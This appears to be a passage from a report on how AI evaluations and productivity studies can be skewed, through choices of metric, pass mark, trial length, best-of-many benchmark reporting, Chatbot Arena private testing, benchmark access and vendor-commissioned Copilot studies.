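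Companies increasingly use AI models as graders. Carro and colleagues advise against grading a model with itself or another from the same family, because models tend to rate their own output more highly. The order of two answers can also affect the grader's verdict.

How long the grader spends may matter even more. In an informal note, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that one of its researchers re-examined an AI model's project based on the video game Slay the Spire and found moderate problems that had not been obvious at the first scoring. Most were problems that take time to surface, or that only a careful reader or an experienced player would notice. In the researcher's experience, AI work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, whereas a first look at human work is more informative. This is one person's impression, but if it is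 right, a hurried grader will unintentionally favour the AI over the staff.

### The metric and the pass mark

Counting tickets gives a ten-minute password reset the same weight as an hour-long billing dispute. If the company weights each ticket by the staff time it takes, the AI's result falls from 74 per cent to 57 per cent (10,200 of 18,000 minutes). Even 57 per cent may be too high, because it assumes that the hard tickets the AI resolves would take staff as long as the ones it can't.

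Becker and colleagues note that several field experiments in software development measured output by counting lines of code, code submissions or completed tasks. AI can raise all of these without making anyone more productive, for example if it writes longer code to do the same thing or if developers split one job into several. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code without a matching increase in software releases.

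Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. According to Kwa, standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though some colleagues at METR disagree. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an eightfold increase in code when its researchers' effective output has perhaps doubled.

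Choices made in the analysis can also change the result after the data are collected. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 assessing whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Someone with a conclusion to defend could have published only the high or low figure, but METR gave the range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

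A company can choose a pass mark that favours the decision it has already made. If the AI resolved 74 per cent of tickets in a pilot, a company that wants to buy it can set the mark at 70 per cent, and one that does not can set it at 75. With a small sample, the result also depends on chance. If the AI's true rate is 74 per cent, a test on 100 randomly drawn tickets will produce a score of at least 70 per cent about 85 times in 100, and at least 75 per cent a little less than half the time.

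The best available model can still fail an evaluation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch applies to its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A vendor and a sceptic could therefore both cite Epoch accurately, the vendor using the index and the sceptic using the work test.

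Many fields set the threshold for statistical significance at 5 per cent, which means they accept a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends 0.5 per cent for new claims about the effects of AI. A stricter threshold protects against flukes, but it also makes it easier to run a small trial and report no significant effect.

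### The length of the trial and the costs left out

A short trial misses problems that take time to appear. If customers reopen a tenth of the tickets that the AI seemed to resolve, but only after two or three weeks, a one-week trial shows a resolution rate of 74 per cent and a two-month trial shows 67 per cent.

A short trial can make a good system look bad, because people need time to learn how to use it. Suppose staff check every answer before it goes out, taking five minutes per ticket in the first week but only two once they know what to look for. At 1,000 tickets a month, checking time falls from 5,000 minutes to 2,000, and the net saving in staff time rises from 29 to 46 per cent. A commissioner who opposes the purchase would end the trial after the first week, while the measured saving is still 29 per cent.

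The original 90 per cent falls to 46 per cent when the company includes all its tickets, weights them by staff time and subtracts the time spent checking the AI's answers. The lower figure still leaves out the licence fee, the work of setting up the system and any harm from wrong answers that get past the check. If checking took a little over ten minutes a ticket, there would be no saving, although the AI would still resolve 90 per cent of routine tickets.

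An opponent can combine choices in the same way. In the balanced sample of 100 tickets of each kind, the AI resolves 57 per cent of tickets, but these account for only 37 per cent of staff time because hard tickets take up most of it. Counting five minutes of checking per ticket lowers that figure to 20 per cent. The opponent could also leave out benefits, such as answers for customers who write at night.

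The vendor can also change the units. If staff spend 46 per cent less time on the same tickets, they handle about 84 per cent more tickets per hour of work. Both figures describe the same saving, but the second sounds more impressive.

An evaluation that stops timing when a developer finishes writing code can record a productivity gain but miss extra work for colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more autonomous agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision.

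### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to find out whether AI saves time is to ask the people who use it. Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to test how far such answers can be trusted. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

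Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had also wrongly predicted cuts, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. The trial still relied on self-reporting, because the developers recorded their own times. But they only had to report how long each task took, not guess how long it would have taken under the other condition. They had also defined the tasks before each one was randomly assigned to a condition, so writing longer code or splitting work into smaller tasks could not make the AI look better.

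The slowdown was less certain than the gap between belief and measurement. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent, and chance alone would produce so large a difference roughly 3 per cent of the time. That meets the usual threshold for statistical significance but not the stricter one that Kelly and colleagues later proposed. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the probability of a true slowdown at 66 to 79 per cent and shows that repeat trials could plausibly have found large effects in either direction.

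METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean AI tools were not useful in general. The paper includes a warning that the finding might not apply to other settings or future models. Anyone who opposes buying a coding tool can still quote the 19 per cent figure accurately, but they will mislead their audience if they leave out the date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

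METR did not trust these numbers and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

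This did not require anyone at METR to want a low figure, but a commissioner who did want one could copy the design and correctly describe it as a randomised trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an idea of how much the sample matters. The overall speed-up was about 6 per cent, but estimates for different tasks and developers ranged from 5 to 25 per cent. The estimate rose to 20 per cent when the analyst deliberately favoured tasks and developers with high speed-ups, to see what selection might be hiding.

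METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. The size of the speedup is much less clear, because METR's methods since then have measured different things.

In a survey of 349 technical workers early in 2026, METR (2026) asked about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but unimportant, such as building a dashboard that a project does not really need. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least ten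 times on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and judged that both were overstating their gains.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used the tool. It treated this as an upper limit, well above the true gain in productivity. A company that wanted an impressive number could use the same method and leave out that caveat.

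By November 2026 METR was piloting a design that avoids some of the selection problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could no longer hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand, and nobody had to work without AI. But the result covers only one task and measures the gain over an older model, so it cannot show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

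### Signs in a published report

A reader can check many of these choices without access to the system or the raw data:

- The report should say where the tasks came from and how common each kind is in real work. If it gives results for each kind separately, readers can apply their own mix. A support desk with 300 routine, 300 moderate and 400 hard tickets would see the AI in the example resolve 53 per cent of them.
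- The comparator should be what the buyer would otherwise use, with the same information and a similar amount of preparation.
- The exact model version, settings, tools and budget should be there, and should match what the customer will get.
- Readers should look for who graded the work, how long they spent on it, and whether they knew which answers came from the AI.
- The headline should answer the question that the buyer cares about. A report on cost savings that leads with user satisfaction or lines of code needs an explanation, and so does a summary that is more enthusiastic than the results.
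- A pass mark means more if the report gives the date on which someone set it and the reason for choosing it.
- Numbers for the people who refused, dropped out or held back tasks matter as much as the number who finished.
- Staff time for checking and correcting should appear on the cost side, including the time of people who did not use the AI themselves.

Gaps in such a report are common and often innocent. Kelly and colleagues note that studies of AI frequently leave out details of model versions, prompts and changes to the original plan. One favourable choice is weak evidence of a motive, since every evaluator has to choose something. The evidence is stronger when the sample, comparator, metric and omitted costs all favour the same side, especially if the report leaves out a less flattering figure that could have been calculated from the available data.

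Kelly and colleagues also distinguish between researchers who disclose what they did, those who share their data and materials, and those whose claims an independent party has checked. Most of the signs above depend on disclosure alone so, like the checklists for drug trials, they cannot reveal tests that the commissioner ran but did not publish.

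## Running many benchmarks and reporting the best

A developer can test a model many times, or on many benchmarks, and publish only the best results. This makes the model look better than it is, even if every published figure is accurate.

### How much the best of ten flatters

Suppose that, in the long run, a model answers 70 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly. On a test of 200 such questions, luck will push its score above or below 70 per cent. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that error, is 3.2 percentage points:

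*√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032*

If the developer runs ten of these tests, each with 200 new questions, the scores will average about 70 per cent. But the highest will be about 75 per cent, because the highest of ten independent scores tends to be 1.54 standard errors above the average. Running more tests raises the best score, and using more questions per test lowers it.

| Tests run | Expected best score, 200 questions each | Expected best score, 2,000 questions each |
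|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| 50 | 77.3% | 72.3% |

The average of the ten scores would be a much better estimate than the highest, with a standard error of about 1 point. A developer that wants a low score, perhaps on a test of a dangerous ability, can report the lowest of the ten, which will be about 65 per cent.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, so that a lucky score on one does not make a lucky score on another more likely. Running the same 200 questions ten times breaks that assumption, because a model that happens to find those questions easy will do well every time. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten will be about 73.5 per cent, and at 0.9 it will be about 71.6 per cent. A model that gives identical answers each time gains nothing from the repeats. But if the 200 questions happen to suit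 the model, all ten scores will be too high, and rerunning them will not reveal the error.

Developers usually compare different versions of a model, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true accuracies of ten versions vary around 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 75.9 per cent, but the version with that score will have a true accuracy of about 71.6 per cent. Testing the winner again on new questions removes the inflation, because the chance that raised its first score does not carry over.

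Selective reporting also works across benchmarks. If two equally good models are tested on the same 12 benchmarks, each will lead on about six. Either developer can then publish a chart showing only the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that started in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisation that runs it, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes account of how strong each model's opponents were. Leaving ties aside, the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model will beat the other:

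*chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))*

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64 per cent of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead should win 52 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the Arena and published a score only for the one they preferred. They assembled records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the unreleased models, they collected several thousand votes between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including the Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because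 a model can give the wrong answer about who trained it.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that a developer who tested 20 versions and kept the best would gain about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, a figure that seems to be left over from an earlier draft.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. They are right, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still raises its score without improving its model, by about six points on average when the margins are about 20 points either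 way. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena estimates the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between versions.

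The two sides disagree less about luck than they appear to. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 for the same case, using an approximation that overestimates the effect for so few models. The larger gains come from testing versions that differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the paper's example, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points will reflect a real preference among Arena voters.

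LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a reasonable defence if the developer then releases the winning version, but a rival that entered only one version is still at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one when its developer tests several versions and reports only the best. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues reply that only some developers seemed to know about it.

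Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 30 per cent. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data beat a reference model 23.5 per cent of the time, and the copy trained with 70 per cent Arena data beat it 49.9 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, neither copy trained on Arena data beat the one trained without it. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the answers to the 500 prompts, so the experiment did not measure human voters' preferences.

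Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its staff began the study after noticing that one of their models was appearing less often than its rivals. LMArena was defending its own product. It later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. That should remove most of the luck from the score, though readers will still not know how the other versions did.

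### Llama 4 Maverick

The defence of private testing fails if the developer releases a different version from the one that earned the score. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model, but the Arena score it advertised, 1417, came from an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

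LMArena then released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the rank, since many models had nearly the same score and some widely used ones ranked below much older systems.

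heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score was for a different model from the one they could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

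In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, but he was leaving to start his own company after disagreements with Meta. He had also said he had hardly been involved with the company's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

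Using different models for different benchmarks can produce a set of scores that no single model could achieve. For example, if one version scores 80 per cent on coding and 60 per cent on conversation, and another scores the reverse, a developer could report 80 per cent on both even though neither version scored that on both.

### FrontierMath and access to the questions

A developer can also gain an advantage by paying for a benchmark and seeing its questions. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about.

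In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around when o3 was announced, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to all but a holdout set of 50. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. Later in 2025, it added a harder tier of 50 problems and held out 20 of them.

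In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The drop doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. But a developer that promises not to train on the questions can still use them to decide which version of a model to release. The benchmark's owner can use a holdout set to check for both practices, but it has to run the check and publish the result.

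### Selling training data and ranking the customers

Some companies both sell training data to AI developers and rank the developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards and has had OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests on which its customers do well. It could also favour them by accident if the people who write its training examples also judge the models, because a model trained on their answers will tend to write the way they like.

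Bansal and Maini simulated two data companies to see how large the accidental effect might be. GPT-4o stood in for one company's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other's. The two models had nearly equal scores on Chatbot Arena at the time. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new queries.

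As judges, GPT-4o and Claude each preferred the copy trained on its own answers, GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and Claude 61 per cent. No commercial motive was involved, and the new queries were not in the training data.

The experiment used AI models, which tend to favour their own writing, so a group of human experts with varied tastes might be less biased. Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings. But the conflict of interest has since grown. In June 2025 Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of a $14 billion deal, according to The Decoder.

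Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests, and suggest internal barriers like those banks must keep between departments with conflicting interests. Readers could use the disclosure to decide which rankings to doubt, but using judges who had no part in making the training data would address the bias itself.

### What developers and outsiders report

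In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they checked only for the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

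In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside group reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside groups supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have published these details in technical reports that the database did not include. Even so, a reader comparing the two sets of results usually could not have repeated either.

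The study found that 98.2 per cent of pairings of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. That party was often an outsider, especially on safety benchmarks, where developers were the only source for less than 1 per cent of results. Developers were the only source for 15 per cent of results on benchmarks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of 181 sets of results that came from more than one organisation, 52 per cent contained results that differed by more than the study's threshold of 5 per cent.

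A difference that large can have an innocent cause. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Without the test settings, readers cannot tell whether a difference came from a change like this or from a developer reporting its luckiest run.

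Reuel and colleagues could examine only published results, so their figures do not show how many runs developers left out. None of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration, which might have let readers find out.

### When secret questions help and when they don't

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, so one might expect the scores to become a better guide to how useful a model is. Dave and colleagues explored this in a simulation where six developers competed for 51 groups of customers, while investors, a regulator and the press also reacted to benchmark scores. Each developer had different strengths in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

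In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, the gap narrowed on ten of the 13 benchmarks when all of them switched from public to private questions. It widened on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. When the developers followed fixed rules instead, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on four.

The gap changed because the private questions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 60 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and a public clinical benchmark gives knowledge 65 per cent of the weight. The model's score is 67. If the private questions weight the two skills equally, its score rises to 70, although the model is no more useful to doctors. On most of the simulated benchmarks, the change in weighting lowered scores instead, because it shifted weight away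 from the skills that developers had concentrated on. When Dave and colleagues gave the skills exactly the same weights in the private questions as in the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

Dave and colleagues chose the weights by hand and write that the simulation "predicts no real market". In the fixed-rule runs, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened if the initial set of benchmarks included one on specialist knowledge. The simulation also treats preventing memorised answers as part of the change in the mix of skills, so it can't separate the two effects. The count of ten and three is therefore less useful than the explanation for it, which gives buyers a reason to ask what skills a secret benchmark tests.

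### Choosing benchmarks honestly

A developer has to choose which benchmarks to run and report. At least 635 are available, and running all of them would be expensive and mostly pointless. Someone buying a coding tool, for example, has little use for its score on clinical reasoning. Developers also have to compare versions of a model before they release one. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be justified, for example to keep an unreleased model anonymous.

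Reporting the best result is misleading when readers mistake it for a typical one. A developer can prevent this by stating how many versions and runs it tried, and by listing every benchmark it ran on the released model, including those on which the model did badly. If the list is long, the developer can put the benchmarks that matter most to buyers first and explain why it chose them. It should also disclose the settings, the exact model version, who paid for each benchmark, and who could see the questions.

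A reader who learns that 75 per cent was the best score from ten independent tests, each with 200 questions, can work out that the model's real accuracy is probably closer to 70 per cent. Better still, the developer could choose a version of the model using one set of questions and report its score on another.

Most of this depends on the developer's honesty, but a leaderboard's operator can see how many versions each developer has entered. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private version's score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models. Under that policy, it could still print, next to each score, the number of versions the developer had tested.

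## Studies used to sell and buy AI systems

An organisation choosing an AI office assistant wants to know how much time its staff will save and whether the saving is worth the price. Benchmark scores are of little use for this. Bodies with very different interests have studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams that had a list price of $30 per user per month in 2025. Reported savings range from about 12 minutes to about an hour a day. Microsoft updated the product often, so the studies did not all test the same version.

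### Forrester's imaginary company

The best-known figure in favour of Copilot is a 116 per cent return on investment over three years. It comes from Forrester (2025), a study that Microsoft commissioned from the consulting arm of a research firm. Forrester's method, called Total Economic Impact, is meant to help companies decide what to buy and to help vendors with "communicating their value proposition to clients".

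Forrester interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations and surveyed 367 people whose employers used Copilot. It had no comparison group of companies without Copilot. It used the answers to build a "composite organization", an imaginary company with 25,000 employees and $6.25 billion in annual revenue. This company buys 3,000 licences in the first year and has 10,000 by the third. Forrester then estimated what the company would gain and spend, discounting future sums by 10 per cent a year.

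| Item | Value over three years |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $18.8 million |
| More sales and better customer retention | $14.8 million |
| Faster training of new staff and lower turnover | $3.2 million |
| **Total benefits** | **$36.8 million** |
| Training and time spent learning | $6.9 million |
| Licences | $5.7 million |
| Installation and management | $4.4 million |
| **Total costs** | **$17.1 million** |

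The return is the net benefit, $19.7 million, divided by the cost.

Some of the assumptions are cautious. Forrester assumes each user saves nine hours a month, or about 26 minutes per working day, but it counts only half of that time as productive and takes off another 10 per cent for risk. It also has the company spending more on training than on licences.

The sales figures are harder to defend. By the third year, Copilot is supposed to bring in 2.7 per cent more potential customers, raise the share who buy from 20 to 20.5 per cent, and improve customer retention by 1 per cent. For a company of this size, these changes add $159 million in revenue, of which Forrester counts 7.8 per cent as profit. To credit Copilot with the half-point rise in the share who buy, a manager has to rule out the effects of the economy, prices and the sales team, and the study provides no comparator for doing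 so.

The return would still be positive without those figures. If Copilot had no effect on sales but saved the sales, marketing and customer service staff as much time as everyone else, the return would be about 83 per cent. If those staff gained nothing, it would be 29 per cent.

Forrester discloses that Microsoft supplied the names of the customers to interview and commented on the study, but did not sit in on the interviews. Forrester kept editorial control and says it rejects changes that contradict its findings. A separate firm helped run the survey. Nothing here suggests that anyone altered a number, but a vendor has little reason to nominate a customer who regrets the purchase, and the survey also covered only people with experience of Copilot at organisations that used it. Forrester "strongly advises that readers use their own estimates". This is good advice, but readers who see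 only the 116 per cent figure will miss it.

### One British trial, two reports

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 officials in 12 organisations received Copilot licences from October to December 2024. The trial was part of a British government initiative to increase AI use across the public sector.

Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey, which had no comparison group. One question asked how much time Copilot saved them each day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

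Capping the top answer at 60 minutes probably lowered the average, but the average covers only the 36 per cent of licence holders who replied. If the others had saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That is surely too low, since about 80 per cent of licence holders were active users, though a single use in the previous 30 days counted as active.

The Government Digital Service warned that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how people had spent the time. It also listed practical problems, such as the Christmas holidays, busy staff and users who were reluctant to rely on a tool they would soon lose. Nearly all of these could have made Copilot look worse than it was. It did not list the lack of a comparison group, which could have made Copilot look better. None of this shows that anyone designed the survey to get a good result, and asking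 users is the cheapest way to study 20,000 people.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its part of the trial separately in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had 1,000 licences and gave about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for a week, and 300 returned usable diaries.

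For each task, people recorded how long it had taken and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike those who ran the larger survey, the department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on making images into a loss of half an hour.

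The department did not publish a daily total, but multiplying the average saving on each kind of task by the number of those tasks in the diaries gives an estimate of about 610 hours for 300 people in one week, or 24 minutes per person per working day. Without the correction, the estimate would have been nearly an hour a day. The department cautions that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, because the aims and methods differed. But the two reports seem to roughly agree on how much time people thought they had saved.

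The studies differ on what the saved time was worth. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This finding is limited because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, the department collected little data on it, and only six colleagues without licences gave their views. Opponents of Copilot who quote it as proof that the tool does not work overstate the evidence, as salespeople do with the 26-minute figure.

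The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst grade the work blind. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and their summaries were better. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. On data analysis they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a time saving. With two or three people in each group, a single weak spreadsheet user could account for the data analysis result. The slide results still illustrate how a study that records only time can miss a loss of accuracy.

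The department withdrew the licences when the pilot ended. In September 2025, Thomas and Woolgar wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the department was still assessing Copilot's value for money and environmental impact.

### Small savings and large orders

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also took part in the trial and went ahead with Copilot. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that it would start with 32,000 licences and have 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, HMRC had used a randomised design and found a saving of about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day. The two figures are consistent, since two million hours a year across 50,000 people is 40 hours each. If they come from the same pilot, HMRC placed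 one of the largest orders for Copilot after one of the lowest estimates of the time it saves.

The Department for Work and Pensions designed its study more carefully than most. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with answers from 2,535 staff who did not have it. Before collecting any data, the analysts fixed the outcomes, the statistical models and the eleven tests they would run. They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

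The 19-minute estimate depends on an adjustment for people's interest in AI. Without it, the estimate was between 10 and 12 minutes. The analysts say that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, so the raw comparison hides some of the benefit. This is plausible, but users rated their earlier interest only after months of using Copilot, and the department accepts that the experience may have affected their answers. The analysts had committed in advance to the model that includes this adjustment, so they did not choose the higher figure after seeing both.

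The 19 minutes also looks like an average per task rather than a total daily saving. The department published separate estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, and their average is 19. Together they add up to more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30 per cent of users said that Copilot saved them more than one hour. When asked directly about their total saving, users gave answers that would average about 37 minutes by the Government Digital Service's method. Anyone who compares the headline figures of 19 and 26 minutes and concludes that the comparison group removed a quarter of the benefit is therefore probably comparing two different quantities.

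### Australia's hour a day

Australia had run its Copilot trial earlier, in the first half of 2024, with about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates government technology, evaluated it with the consulting firm Nous Group. In the agency's *Evaluation findings*, 69 per cent of survey respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster, and 86 per cent of participants wanted to keep it. Participants thought they saved around an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches. Up to 7 per cent said Copilot added time to some activities.

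The Copilot trial had no comparison group. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* explains that participants volunteered or were chosen by their agencies, and that 73 per cent of those who answered the first survey were already optimistic about Copilot. The agency says its sample was probably biased in Copilot's favour. It also reports that the final survey, with 831 responses, had a margin of error within 5 per cent. That margin accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for enthusiasts being more likely to join, which a larger number of responses wouldn't correct.

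The Treasury's Australian Centre for Evaluation, which had helped design the national evaluation, ran a separate one of 218 Treasury staff over 14 weeks. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports more mixed results. By the end, 62 per cent of participants said they had saved time on basic administration, but 59 per cent said Copilot gave little or no help with their tasks. Managers often saw no difference in their teams, whereas about 65 per cent of managers in the national evaluation saw an improvement.

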